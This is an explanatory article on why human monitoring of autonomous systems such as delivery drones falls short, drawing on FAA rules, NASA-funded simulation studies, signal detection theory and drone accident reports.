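# The Limits of Monitoring in Human-Autonomy Teams under Workload and Time Pressure

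## What would perfect monitoring be, and why do human-autonomy teams need monitoring at all?

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous systems that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. A pilot and an automated copilot can form such a team, and so can a remote operator and a fleet of delivery drones. Some members of the team monitor others, which means checking their work to find problems and act on them. Monitoring has limits because the monitor may lack the data that would reveal a problem, see the problem too late, be busy with something else, or not be looking. Much of the research on these limits comes from aviation, where automation does much of the flying but a human is still responsible for the flight.

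The definition of the team leaves room for argument about what counts as a member. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues ask that a machine teammate perform its role with some independence and that the people and machines need each other's work. They also think a full teammate would have more autonomy than current systems have. The exact threshold matters little for monitoring, which is needed whenever a machine acts without waiting for instructions and a person depends on the result.

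### One operator, many drones

The drone delivery company Wing describes an arrangement of this kind. Its pilots in remote operations centers each oversee many simultaneous flights across whole service areas. A single flight needs no human interaction. The navigation system plans the route, the aircraft flies it, and the system runs its own health checks and flags any trouble.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), issued to Wing for the summer of 2025, allowed one remote pilot to operate up to 50 small drones at once in areas closed to outsiders. It required the control station to show each drone's altitude, position, direction and speed, the strength of its control link, the state of its navigation signal and battery, and its distance from the station. The station also had to alert the pilot to a lost link, degraded performance or a drone leaving its permitted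 area.

Suppose an operator has thirty drones in the air or about to leave, and one has a battery too weak for its trip. The drone's software has cleared it to depart. Why should the operator have to check?

### Authority moves and responsibility stays

Authority is permission to carry out an action, and responsibility is being answerable for its outcome, whoever carried it out. When a person hands a job to a machine, the machine gets the authority to act, but responsibility stays with people. Software may decide that a drone is fit to fly, but if the drone comes down on a road, a person will have to explain what happened to an investigator.

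Under the US rule 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency, the pilot may break other rules of the same part as far as the emergency requires. In a talk that Aerospace America (2026) reported, Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, said that the rule also binds a remote pilot, however much automation is in use. She argued that a person can give authority to a machine and take it back, but cannot give away responsibility for a safe outcome.

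Neogi and colleagues call the result an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one agent has permission to do the job and another is responsible for the outcome. The mismatch creates work because the responsible person has to get information about what the machine is doing, examine it and be ready to step in. A chart of who performs which function doesn't show this work. Neogi and colleagues give the example of an automatic hover mode for electric aircraft that take off vertically. Engineers proposed it because these aircraft are hard to control as they change from forward flight to hover. But some versions would take over part of the flying and still require the pilot to check the displays often to keep track of what the mode is doing.

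Monitoring is useful only while the person can still act on what it reveals. Pritchett counts only two major systems on an airliner as fully automated: the flight control computers, which turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, and the digital controllers that run the engines. Pilots cannot intervene in either during flight. They can only refuse to take off if something looks wrong at start-up, so certification has to examine these systems with particular care. For everything else, including the autopilot, the pilot has to check closely enough and often enough to step in as fast as the automation can fail.

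The rules for drones depend on how they are flown. According to the eCFR, most of Part 91, which contains section 91.3, does not apply to small drones flown under a separate set of rules, Part 107. In Wing's 2025 waiver, issued under Part 107, the FAA made a named "Responsible Person" at the company directly responsible for safety and required the remote pilot to ensure that a failure in one drone did not endanger the others. According to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*, companies that deliver packages beyond the pilot's sight need air carrier certification and either an exemption or a waiver. The exclusion from Part 91 for Part 107 drones does not cover aircraft flown on that basis.

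Part 108, a rule the FAA proposed in 2025, would shift the compliance burden from the individual pilot to the operating company, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS. Under the proposal, as described in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* ("beyond visual line of sight"), larger operations would need an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review on December 3, 2026. If it takes effect as proposed, the company and its supervisor will be responsible for the flights, but software will still do the flying, so someone will still have to monitor it.

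### The double bind

In 1985, the psychologist David Woods identified a worse problem for the responsible person than having an extra task. In *Cognitive Technologies*, he examined an imaginary but typical expert system, a program that asks its user for data, works out a solution and presents it. The user is responsible for the outcome and may overrule the program, so formally the user has all the authority that this responsibility requires.

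Woods doubted that the user has authority in practice. The program controls the exchange, and the user's only real options at the end are to accept the solution or reject it. The user can end up rejecting everything, finding or inventing reasons to think the machine unreliable, or accepting everything because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. A user who accepts everything in effect gives up the decision but remains responsible for it. This is the responsibility-authority double bind. Woods contrasted it with referring a problem to a human specialist, where people generally hand over authority and responsibility together and the specialist becomes the one who solves the problem.

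Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator when the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. Woods added that telling good machine solutions from bad ones takes expertise, which people may lose once the machine does the daily work. Without that expertise, they cannot tell when to overrule the machine, so the right to do so is of little use.

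Pilots of delivery drones can face the same bind. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez et al., 2024), Wing's own pilots took part in simulated flights where the main intervention was to pause the delivery system, which stopped further drones from taking off. Pausing makes sense in a storm, but it gives a pilot with a slight doubt about one battery a poor choice between stopping new deliveries across the area and letting the doubt go. A pilot who paused at every doubt would soon lose the job, but supervising requires pausing for some of them.

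### Checking results and checking reasons

How much the responsible person has to do depends on what "checking" means. Pritchett distinguishes two meanings. A monitor can examine only the outcomes of another agent's work, or also what went into it: whether the data made sense and came from a trustworthy source, whether the agent calculated the right thing from them, and whether its commands had the intended effect.

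Outcome checking takes less effort, but the operator needs enough experience to recognize a wrong result on sight. In the battery example, the operator sees a 70% charge before departure and has to know whether that is enough. The same reading that is often enough may be too low in a cold headwind with a heavy parcel and an aging battery.

Input checking would catch the difference. The operator would need to know the parcel's weight, the wind, the temperature, the battery's age and the planned route, and then estimate the energy required, which is nearly the same calculation the software has already done. The operator also has to receive that information. In Wing's waiver, the FAA required the control station to display data that included the battery's condition but not the payload or the wind. An operator with only that data could check outcomes but would struggle to check the reasoning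 behind them.

In the more thorough method, the user works out a separate solution and compares it with the machine's. Woods noticed that the team then has two agents doing the same job, and he left open whether this makes it more reliable than a team whose two agents contribute different things. The duplication also removes much of the reason for having the machine. If a human must redo the full calculation for each of thirty drones before it departs, the drones can leave no faster than the human can calculate.

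### The work assigned and the effort it costs

Either kind of checking adds to the monitor's taskload, the amount and timing of the work assigned. An observer can measure taskload by counting, for example, the drones in flight or the checks due per hour. Workload is the effort a particular person needs to handle that taskload. A new operator and an experienced one monitoring the same thirty drones have the same taskload, but the new operator will probably have a higher workload.

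In a study by Adams and colleagues, six Wing pilots each supervised simulated deliveries for an hour with an average of roughly 27 to 31 drones in flight, and for another hour with an average of 76. Wearable sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, pupil size, speech and muscle activity. The researchers used these data to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 as the threshold of overload. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the conditions and generally stayed in the normal range.

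The researchers also calculated what workload to expect, from the tasks and from the average number of drones in flight during the trials, without using the sensor readings. In their model the workload of watching *n* drones is

*w* = *a*(1 + *r* ln *n*)

where *a* is the workload of watching one drone and *r*, which they set at 0.5, governs how fast the total grows. The logarithm reflects an assumption that people scan a crowded display more efficiently than one item at a time. Going from 29 drones to 76 raises *w* by about 18%, whereas a model that charged the same effort for every drone would multiply it by 2.6. Even with this gentle curve, and with the unexpected events added in, the predicted averages were about 78 for the lighter condition and 92 for the heavier, both deep in overload. The sensors did not bear that out.

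Adams and colleagues conclude that their results debunk the theory that pilots perform worse with more drones. Six pilots in a study run jointly with their employer are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because a drone that needs no attention in normal flight adds little to a pilot's work. Pilots can still miss things when their workload is comfortable. When the experimenters questioned them minutes after a report of dangerous weather appeared on the screen, a few pilots had not paused the system, probably because they had not noticed the change.

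### Counting hits and misses

Judging a monitor requires counting what it gets right and wrong. Each check has four possible results, depending on whether a problem exists and whether the monitor reports one.

| | Monitor reports a problem | Monitor reports no problem |
|---|---|---|
| **A problem exists** | Hit | Miss |
| **No problem exists** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The hit rate is the share of real problems that the monitor reports, or hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the monitor reports as problems, or false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct passes.

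We can learn very little about monitoring from a hit rate alone. Suppose 10 of 1,000 departing drones have a battery too weak for the trip (the figures are invented). An operator can catch all 10 without checking any batteries by holding back every drone. The hit rate is then 100%, but the operator has also held back the 990 sound drones, so the false alarm rate is 100% and no parcels are delivered. An operator who lets every drone go, which also requires no checking, has no false alarms and is right about 99% of departures, but catches none of the weak batteries.

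These two operators are the two users in Woods's double bind, one who always rejects the machine's output and one who always accepts it. Woods proposed treating the filtering of machine output this way, and he distinguished how well a person can tell good solutions from bad ones from how much evidence the person wants before rejecting one. An operator who asks for less evidence will catch more weak batteries but also ground more sound drones. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the operator has to get better at telling the cases apart.

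### The standard of perfection

Perfect monitoring means finding every problem early enough to correct it and raising no false alarms. Every check in the table would then be either a hit or a correct pass. The table doesn't record timing, so it counts a hit after the drone has run out of power the same as one before take-off. The definition therefore has to include timeliness separately.

Two collisions in Arizona show why human-autonomy teams need monitoring. According to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an independent site's copy of the federal accident record, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson nine minutes apart. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. They found no obstruction in the morning scan, at about 6:58. The crane had arrived at 5:30, but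 its crew erected it between 7:30 and 8:00, after the scan, and the first drone hit it at 9:49.

The scan may well have been accurate, since no raised boom stood in the way at 6:58, and a tally of checks would include it as a correct pass. It went out of date about an hour later, and the next scan was not due until midday. The second drone left the delivery center at 9:56, seven minutes after the first impact, and hit the crane at 9:58. The crane operator already knew by then that something had struck the boom. Someone at Amazon could have kept the second drone on the ground if the news had arrived within those seven minutes.

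The definition also depends on what counts as a problem. Neogi and colleagues note that a monitor's measured accuracy changes with the criterion, which may be an operational objective or an idealized model of the process. For example, if a drone's battery drains faster than the model predicts but the drone still gets home, an alert about the battery is a hit under the model but a false alarm under the objective. No form of monitoring performed perfectly in the simulated drone delivery operation they describe.

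Imperfect monitoring would matter less if the law required only reasonable effort from a person in a workable position. Pritchett objects that designers often assume the person is in such a position. She wants them to establish first whether the person could detect the failure even in theory, given the information that arrives in real time and what the person knows about how the machine will use it. They should then ask whether, after a reasonable reaction time, the aircraft would still respond quickly enough for the person to take over and recover. Neogi and colleagues similarly note that relying on the pilot to deal with a fault may not be viable in a safety assessment if the pilot would have too little time, awareness of the situation or remaining skill. Under Section 91.3, the pilot in command remains directly responsible even in these cases.

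## What did a simulated drone delivery team show about perfect monitoring?

Designers can use simulation to examine Pritchett's first question, whether anyone could detect a failure even in theory. With NASA funding, her group at Penn State did this for the weak battery between 2021 and 2024. They simulated a team that delivers cookies by drone, gave one drone a degraded battery and calculated how accurately the team's monitoring could detect it.

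Accounts of the work are scattered. *Computational Modeling of Monitoring within Human-Autonomy Teams with Distributed Information* (Villa and Pritchett, 2022) covers teams whose members hold different data. Pritchett has also described research by Fickett, then in preparation, on checking whether a small electric aircraft has enough charge for its next flight. Neogi and colleagues summarized the simulation results in 2025 but credited Pritchett's group as a whole, so a link to either of the other two accounts is likely but not certain. Two of the summary's five authors, Neogi and Holbrook, were also NASA's technical monitors for the grant behind the 2022 paper, so the summary comes from the sponsor rather than an outside reviewer.

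### Simulating work one action at a time

The group used Work Models that Compute, an open-source C++ program that simulates how several agents carry out an operation. *Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility* (Bhattacharyya, 2016), a master's thesis under Pritchett, describes how it works.

The modeler first breaks the operation into actions, each of which a single agent performs at a particular time. An action reads information, calculates a result from it and writes that result where other actions can read it. In the thesis's air traffic example, the action "command descent speed" reads an aircraft's altitude and distance to the runway, then writes the airspeed the aircraft should fly. Each action also sets when it should next run. The action that updates an aircraft's motion runs every hundredth of a second, while the one that starts the descent runs once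 per aircraft.

The modeler defines the agents separately from the actions and specifies which agent has authority and which has responsibility for each action. The modeler can therefore assign an action to the pilot in one run and to the air traffic controller in the next without changing the action.

The program then repeats a short cycle:

1. It takes the action that is due soonest and moves the clock to that time.
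2. It passes the action to the agent with authority, and the agent carries it out.
3. It looks up who is responsible for the action. If that is a different agent, it creates a monitoring action for the responsible agent, due immediately.
4. It puts the original action back in the queue at its next due time.

As it runs, the program counts the actions each agent performs as that agent's taskload. It also counts a required data exchange between two agents whenever one agent's action reads information that the other's action wrote.

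Because of the third step, the modeler does not have to work out in advance where monitoring will be needed. The responsible agent gets both authority and responsibility for the monitoring action, so that action does not itself need to be monitored.

The simplest agents perform every action immediately and without error. More elaborate agents have limited capacity, and they delay or interrupt actions when overloaded. A monitoring action may then wait while the work it should have checked goes ahead.

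### What it costs to stay responsible

The program's early applications were in air traffic control. Bhattacharyya and Pritchett (2014), in *A computational study of autonomy and authority in air traffic control*, studied autonomy and authority by simulating five arriving aircraft and recording every action each agent had to perform and all the information the agents had to exchange. IJtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, also studied responsibility.

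In their scenario, three aircraft approached Amsterdam's Schiphol airport from two directions and had to merge into one line. The researchers divided the work into eight blocks, such as controlling speed or managing the route, and gave each block to either the flight crews or the air traffic controller. They combined five ways of allocating authority with five ways of allocating responsibility, which made 25 allocations.

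Moving authority from one side to the other did not change the number of ordinary actions, but each separation of authority from responsibility added monitoring actions. In the thesis, Bhattacharyya reported that when one side had all the authority and the other all the responsibility, there could be as many monitoring actions as ordinary ones. This follows from the assumption that the responsible agent checks every action each time it occurs.

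Suppose an arrival takes 100 actions and the controller is responsible for all of them (the figures are invented). If the controller hands 60 to the flight crews, the controller still performs 40 and must now monitor the other 60. The controller's total stays at 100 actions, while the team's rises from 100 to 160. By this count, delegation saves the controller nothing, but the count treats a glance at a display as equal to any other action, and a glance may well take less effort. IJtsma and colleagues concluded that an agent's total load depended more on its responsibilities than on its authority.

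The load was also uneven over time. In one allocation, the controller's tasks piled up between 350 and 480 seconds into the run, and bursts of heavy monitoring began at 100, 180 and 480 seconds. An average over the whole arrival would not show these peaks, when a busy controller would be most likely to put off a check.

Bhattacharyya also found that monitoring could require considerably more information transfer than the ordinary work did. The thesis included a deliberately awkward allocation of work in which the air and ground sides had to take turns at steps of the same job, and this also increased the information they had to exchange.

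*Modeling the monitoring inherent within aviation function allocations* (Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2016) presented the method as a way to predict monitoring while designers are still deciding who does what. But in the 2015 study, the monitoring actions were placeholders that the responsible agent completed instantly and perfectly, and no agent made a mistake that monitoring could find. The simulation could therefore measure how much monitoring an allocation would demand, but not whether the monitoring would work.

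IJtsma later used the same program to study a team of astronauts and robots, where the form of monitoring affected how long the mission took and how much information the team exchanged. Two astronauts, three robots and mission control had to inspect and repair a panel, a filter and some wiring on the outside of a spacecraft. The humans were responsible for everything the robots did. In one version, an astronaut had to control and monitor a robot continuously while it replaced a part. This delayed the astronaut's own inspections, which the other agents had to wait for, and the mission took 1 hour 26 minutes. In another version, the astronaut gave the robot its commands beforehand and confirmed the result afterwards. The mission took 1 hour 3 minutes and needed 13% fewer exchanges of information.

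An astronaut who confirms a robot's work afterwards can discover an error only after the robot has made it, and the mission time does not reflect this drawback. Even a well-chosen form of checking may not make the robot worth having. According to Pritchett, IJtsma found that including robots in spacewalks could take more of the astronauts' time than if they did the robots' work themselves, because of the interactions needed to monitor the results.

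### Thirty deliveries and one weak battery

The drone study simulated one day of operations, in which several agents and five electric vehicles carried out 30 missions, for a total of 60 flights. One vehicle had a degraded battery for the monitors to find. If nobody noticed, it would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight.

The researchers varied the number of agents, what each agent could do, how many tasks it could handle, and who had authority and responsibility. They measured each agent's taskload and need for information, and how long the whole operation took. As in the air traffic studies, the program generated the monitoring actions during the run.

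Each time the software clears a drone, the operator responsible for that drone has a check to do. The check can use only the battery data the operator has at that moment. If the operator is busy, the check is delayed, and the drone may leave before the check can stop it.

The group compared three forms of monitoring, called basic, full and extended. Neogi and colleagues do not define them. The names suggest increasing thoroughness, and the forms may correspond to Pritchett's distinction between checking results and checking the reasons behind them, but nothing in the summary confirms this.

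The researchers examined the hit rate and false alarm rate that each form of monitoring could achieve, and none was perfect. The team's accuracy in detecting the degraded battery varied significantly with the timing of the monitoring and with which team member had which data and when. Monitoring also increased the agents' taskload and the amount of data they had to pass to one another.

Neogi and colleagues give no figures for either rate, so the best form may have missed one weak battery in a hundred or one in three. Both would count as imperfect, but a delivery company could probably plan around one in a hundred with a modest reserve of charge, while one in three would be a reason to redesign the operation.

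### Why the timing and the data matter

Pritchett's account of Fickett's research helps explain these results. It describes limits on how often a monitor can correctly detect that an aircraft has too little charge, and a tendency to raise false alarms. Both depend on when the monitor checks and what information the monitor has.

Pritchett contrasts two times for a check, one during the preflight safety routine, while the aircraft is still charging, and a final one that delays take-off. Suppose a drone needs a 70% charge for its next trip and the operator checks it ten minutes before departure, when it is at 50% (these figures are also invented). A sound battery will reach 80% by departure, but a faulty one that charges slowly will reach only 60%, and both show 50% at the time of the check. An operator who reports every drone below 70% will raise a false alarm if the battery is sound, while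 one who assumes that charging will make up the difference will miss the fault if there is one.

A check at departure would distinguish these two batteries. But every drone would have to wait for it, including the great majority with nothing wrong, and the operator would have to be free at that moment. If several drones were due to leave together, some would wait longer or go unchecked.

The other factor is whether the monitor has the same information and knowledge as the agent it is checking, which an operator who sees only the battery's charge does not. Pritchett adds that monitoring may have theoretical limits even when all team members can, in principle, use the same database. An entry may be out of date when the monitor reads it, or the monitor may not know how to estimate the required energy from the entries.

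Sending the monitor more data and asking for more checks might well improve detection of weak batteries. It would also add to the data transfer and taskload that the simulation recorded, and in a team with limited capacity, the extra work could delay another check. The most thorough monitoring plan may therefore not find the most problems in a busy operation.

### Four lessons for designers

Neogi and colleagues draw four lessons from the work, and the simulation supports some of them better than others.

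Agents can choose when to do some of their tasks, but others have to happen at a specific time. To coordinate, they need to be able to communicate and to interrupt what they are doing. Assigning an operator a last battery check before departure is no use if the operator cannot leave a routine task to do it.

The team also has to ensure that monitoring happens at all. A missed check usually goes unnoticed because nothing is wrong, whereas putting off ordinary work has immediate consequences, such as a late delivery. Crew resource management, a body of practice that airline crews use for working together in the cockpit, has come to require monitoring explicitly because crews might otherwise delay or omit it under time pressure. Neogi and colleagues think new kinds of operation might need something similar.

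This lesson seems to come more from experience with airline crews than from the simulation. A simulation can show that a check came too late because the agent was busy, but not that a person who has seen a hundred good batteries will start to skip checks. A simulated agent skips a check only if the modeler has given it a reason to.

The lesson about resources has more direct support. Monitoring takes effort and information, and designers have to provide for both. When taskload increases, agents delay monitoring until it is no longer useful. Neogi and colleagues again recommend an explicit requirement to monitor to guard against this. But an operator with a full schedule can then check the battery on time only by postponing another task, and somebody has to decide which one.

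Monitoring accuracy varies, partly with the criterion used to judge it. Perfect monitoring also faces theoretical obstacles, including taskload, timing and the way the operation unfolds. Better training might help a person use the available data and time, but it could not supply a payload weight missing from the display or change when a drone departs.

### What one battery can establish

A simulated monitor does not get bored or distracted unless someone programs it to. If it misses a weak battery because the data have not arrived, a person with the same data at the same moment can do better only by luck. A simulation without people is most useful for showing limits like this on what people can do. IJtsma and colleagues made a similar point about air traffic when they wrote that some so-called human factors issues are built into an operation, whatever the training or ability of its operators.

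Neogi and colleagues also distinguish failures caused by basic limits of human cognition from those caused by tools, tasks and surroundings poorly suited to people. It makes little sense to blame a miss on an operator's inattention if an operator with unlimited attention would have missed the battery too.

However, the argument applies only to the information in the model. A technician who swaps the batteries may notice that one is swollen, or remember that the same drone came back nearly empty the day before. If the model leaves out such clues, a person could outperform the simulated monitor. A person could also do much worse by misreading a display or forgetting a check. We can't learn from the simulation how often either would happen, so even a published hit rate would not predict how well real operators would perform.

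A weak battery is also fairly easy to monitor, because it has a gauge and an engineer can estimate how much energy a trip needs. No one's display had a similar gauge for the crane that the two Amazon drones hit in Arizona. If monitoring falls short for a battery, there is little reason to expect it to be perfect for obstacles or unfamiliar software faults, though the simulation gives no rates for these.

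The study is a counterexample to the belief that a team will catch every problem if its members do their jobs, but it covers only one operation and does not prove that perfect monitoring is impossible everywhere. A company with two drones, an operator with no other duties and complete data before every take-off might come very close, though few customers would pay what each delivery would cost.

In the other half of the same NASA project, Cody Fleming's group at Iowa State University studied methods for verifying a design's safety by analyzing a model of it. They found that if the model omits a safety-critical scenario, the results cannot be relied on to show that the system is safe. The same caution applies to the drone simulation, where the weak battery was a problem the researchers had chosen to include.

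Real operators also face problems that a simulation's designers didn't think to include. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major aviation incidents in which pilots prevented a potential disaster. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases the pilots had no defined checklist or procedure for the malfunction. A simulation of known faults leaves out this part of the job, where people may be most valuable.

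IJtsma, Hoekstra and colleagues, in *Computational assessment of different air-ground function allocations*, describe computer simulation as a method for the early phases of design, before functional prototypes and human experiments are possible. Researchers have also run experiments with human operators on similar work. *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, for example, reports a study of whether automation can help operators manage their workload. To find out how much the limits of human attention add to the losses from late or missing data, researchers would have to give real operators the same schedule, displays and weak battery, and compare their hits and false alarms with the simulated team's.

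## Why can a monitor not always tell a problem from normal operation?

In the Penn State simulation, the team's accuracy in detecting a degraded battery depended partly on which member had which data. For example, a trip with a heavy parcel and a headwind might use 55% of a full charge. A gauge reading of 60% is enough for that trip if the battery is healthy, but not if the battery has aged and delivers only four-fifths of what the gauge shows, or 48%. An operator who has only the gauge cannot tell which is the case, however carefully they read it. (These battery figures, and those below, are invented.)

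Even when the evidence is ambiguous, the operator has to decide whether there is a problem, and will sometimes be wrong. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, shows how often the operator will be wrong, given how well the available evidence distinguishes a problem from normal operation.

### Two overlapping distributions

*Beyond detection rate* describes the simplest form of the theory in a discussion of sustained attention. In this form, all of a monitor's evidence falls on a single scale, and the monitor reports a problem whenever the evidence passes a chosen threshold.

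Suppose the operator is looking for degraded batteries and knows only how much charge each drone had left after its last flight. Drones with sound batteries return with 50% on average, and those with degraded batteries return with 30%. Charge varies within each group, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, because some drones carried heavier parcels or met stronger winds. A reading of 40% can therefore come from a sound battery after a hard flight or a degraded battery after an easy one.

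On a graph, the two groups form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = (50 − 30) / 10 = 2

A larger *d′* means that the evidence separates the two groups better. When *d′* is zero, the curves coincide and the evidence does not separate the groups at all.

The operator still has to choose a threshold. One option is to hold back every drone that returned with less than 40% charge, which is midway between the averages. This threshold is one standard deviation above the average for degraded batteries, and 84% of a bell curve lies below such a point, so the operator catches 84% of the degraded batteries. It is also one standard deviation below the average for sound batteries, so the operator holds back 16% of the sound ones by mistake.

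To catch 99% of the degraded batteries, an operator has to raise the threshold to about 53% charge. The average sound drone returns with only 50%, so the operator will also hold back about 63% of the sound drones.

Better information would help. If the operator knew the parcel and the wind for each flight and corrected for them, the spread within each group might shrink from 10 points to 6.7, which would raise *d′* to 3. Catching 99% of the degraded batteries would then mean holding back about 25% of the sound ones, which is much better but probably still more than a company would want.

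People may also perform worse than their information allows. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an automated aid with a *d′* of 3, but they used it so poorly that their performance was close to that of the least efficient models the researchers compared them with.

### Moving the threshold and improving the evidence

Each threshold gives one pair of rates, and plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, known as the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve. Here are four points from the curves for the two values of *d′*:

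| Hit rate | False alarm rate if *d′* = 2 | False alarm rate if *d′* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 84% | 16% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% | 9% |
| 99% | 63% | 25% |

The last few hits add the most false alarms. At a *d′* of 2, raising the hit rate from 50% to 84% adds 14 percentage points to the false alarm rate, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 27.

The operator who holds back every drone is at one end of the curve, where both rates are 100%, and the one who lets every drone go is at the other, where both are zero. Someone who held back drones at random would be on the straight line between these ends. As the Space Weather Prediction Center's *ROC (Receiver Operating Characteristic) curves* explains for forecasts, a curve has to lie above that line to show any skill.

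Researchers can also work backwards from a monitor's record to its *d′*. The formula, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives for bell curves of equal spread, is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the midway threshold, *z*(84%) is 1 and *z*(16%) is −1, which gives 2 again. With this formula, researchers can check whether a monitor that catches more problems has become better at recognizing them or merely quicker to report them.

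In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task that stood in for flying while an automated alert warned them of conflicts (aircraft predicted to pass too close). In one experiment they set the alert to catch 78% of conflicts, with a false alarm rate of 29%. In another they lowered its threshold, and the rates rose to 91% and 47%. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.3 and 1.4 respectively, so the alert had hardly improved at telling a conflict from a near miss.

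Wickens and Colcombe also point out that a display meant for planning has to predict flight paths further ahead than an emergency collision alarm does. The added uncertainty considerably lowers the alert's sensitivity, so pilots who want earlier warnings have to accept more errors from the alert.

### When problems are rare

A false alarm rate of 16% may sound tolerable, but it applies to every normal case, and normal cases usually far outnumber the problems. Suppose one departure in 60 involves a degraded battery. With the midway threshold and a *d′* of 2, the operator can expect 0.84 hits in every 60 checks. The other 59 drones are sound, and 16% of them is 9.4 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

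0.84 / (0.84 + 9.4) ≈ 8%

On average, fewer than one in ten alarms indicates a degraded battery. Moving the threshold to detect 99% of degraded batteries lowers that share to under 3%. Even with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 3, only about 6% of alarms would be real at that hit rate. For half of them to be real, *d′* would have to be about 4.5.

Alarms like these still carry information, but someone has to investigate all of them. Before the check, the chance of a degraded battery was 1.7%. An alarm raises it to 8%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.3%.

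Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argue in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive collision alarm with a low false alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming, because collisions are so rare. According to Wickens and Colcombe, well over half the alarms may be false in some air traffic control systems that predict conflicts. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003) cite a study in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* of a pediatric intensive care unit where 86% of the alarms were false.

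Laboratory experiments can hide how often alerts would be false when real problems are rare. More than half of the aircraft that Wickens and Colcombe showed their pilots were on conflicting paths, so 78% of the alerts were real in the experiment with the higher threshold. If only one aircraft in 60 had been a threat, about 4% of the same system's alerts would have been real.

### Data that another team member has

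More data could help the monitor, but the missing data are often elsewhere in the team. The warehouse software records the parcel's weight, the drone measures the wind it is flying through, and a technician knows the battery's history. The operator has none of this information unless somebody passes it on, and it may be out of date by the time it arrives.

Messages can also fail to arrive. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes a simulated mission in which three software pilots flew helicopters. The scout found the enemy and sent a message telling the two waiting attackers to join it. One attacker never received the message and stayed behind indefinitely. It had no sign of a problem, because it would also have received no message if the scout were still searching.

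Having every team member report everything all the time can require far more messages than the task itself. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) estimated the number of messages for a simulated evacuation of civilians by 11 software agents, eight of them helicopter pilots. The agents needed only about 100 messages to do the job in a 15-minute run. Regular reports at the required level of detail would have taken about 50,000, or roughly five per agent per second, and reporting only the start and end of each plan would have taken about 2,000.

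Reporting had other obstacles besides volume. Different research groups had already built and installed the agents, so someone would have had to modify each one to send reports, then modify it again whenever the monitor needed different information. Reporting would also have required a reliable network.

These obstacles depend on the team. Wilkins and colleagues successfully used reports to monitor Army units with hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles, as well as a small team of robots. The members already reported their state or could easily start, for example by carrying a GPS device, and the Army network had plenty of capacity. Domain experts judged fewer than 10% of the resulting alerts unwanted. A delivery company that builds its own drones is probably more like these teams than like the evacuation team, so the burden of sending messages may not be what limits its monitoring.

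Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* (2019), argue that as time gets shorter and there are more things to keep track of, a software agent has to compress or omit some of what it tells a person. They suggest that an agent guiding a driver to many destinations could stop listing every location and describe only the next stop and where the others are densest. This may keep a driver well informed, but it is risky for someone monitoring for problems. If the software reports only that a fleet's average charge is 80%, the operator can't tell that one battery is weak.

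### The same source or a separate one

A monitor that receives everything the acting agent uses can repeat the agent's calculation and catch mistakes in it. But if the data are wrong, the monitor and the agent will both be wrong.

Several drones fell in Britain in 2018 because of wrong data about their batteries. *DJI Matrice 210 RTK* (2019), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a drone that suddenly dropped to the ground from a hover on 20 October, while the pilot's controller showed an estimated 12 minutes and 9 seconds of flight time remaining. The AAIB confirmed that one of the batteries had been reporting too high a charge. Six days later, at Ledbury in Herefordshire, another drone of the same family fell from 4 meters when its motors shut down for lack of charge. The AAIB found that its batteries were indicating 75%.

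A second person reading the same controller would not have helped in either case. In signal detection terms, the faulty gauge gave nearly empty batteries readings in the same range as healthy ones, so no sensible threshold on the reading could have told them apart.

A separate measurement may catch such an error. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice 210* (2019) describes an earlier accident, on 4 September, in which the drone detected low battery voltage about six minutes into the flight and began to land automatically. The voltage warning was right even though the reported charge was too high, but the drone lost power while it was still 20 meters up.

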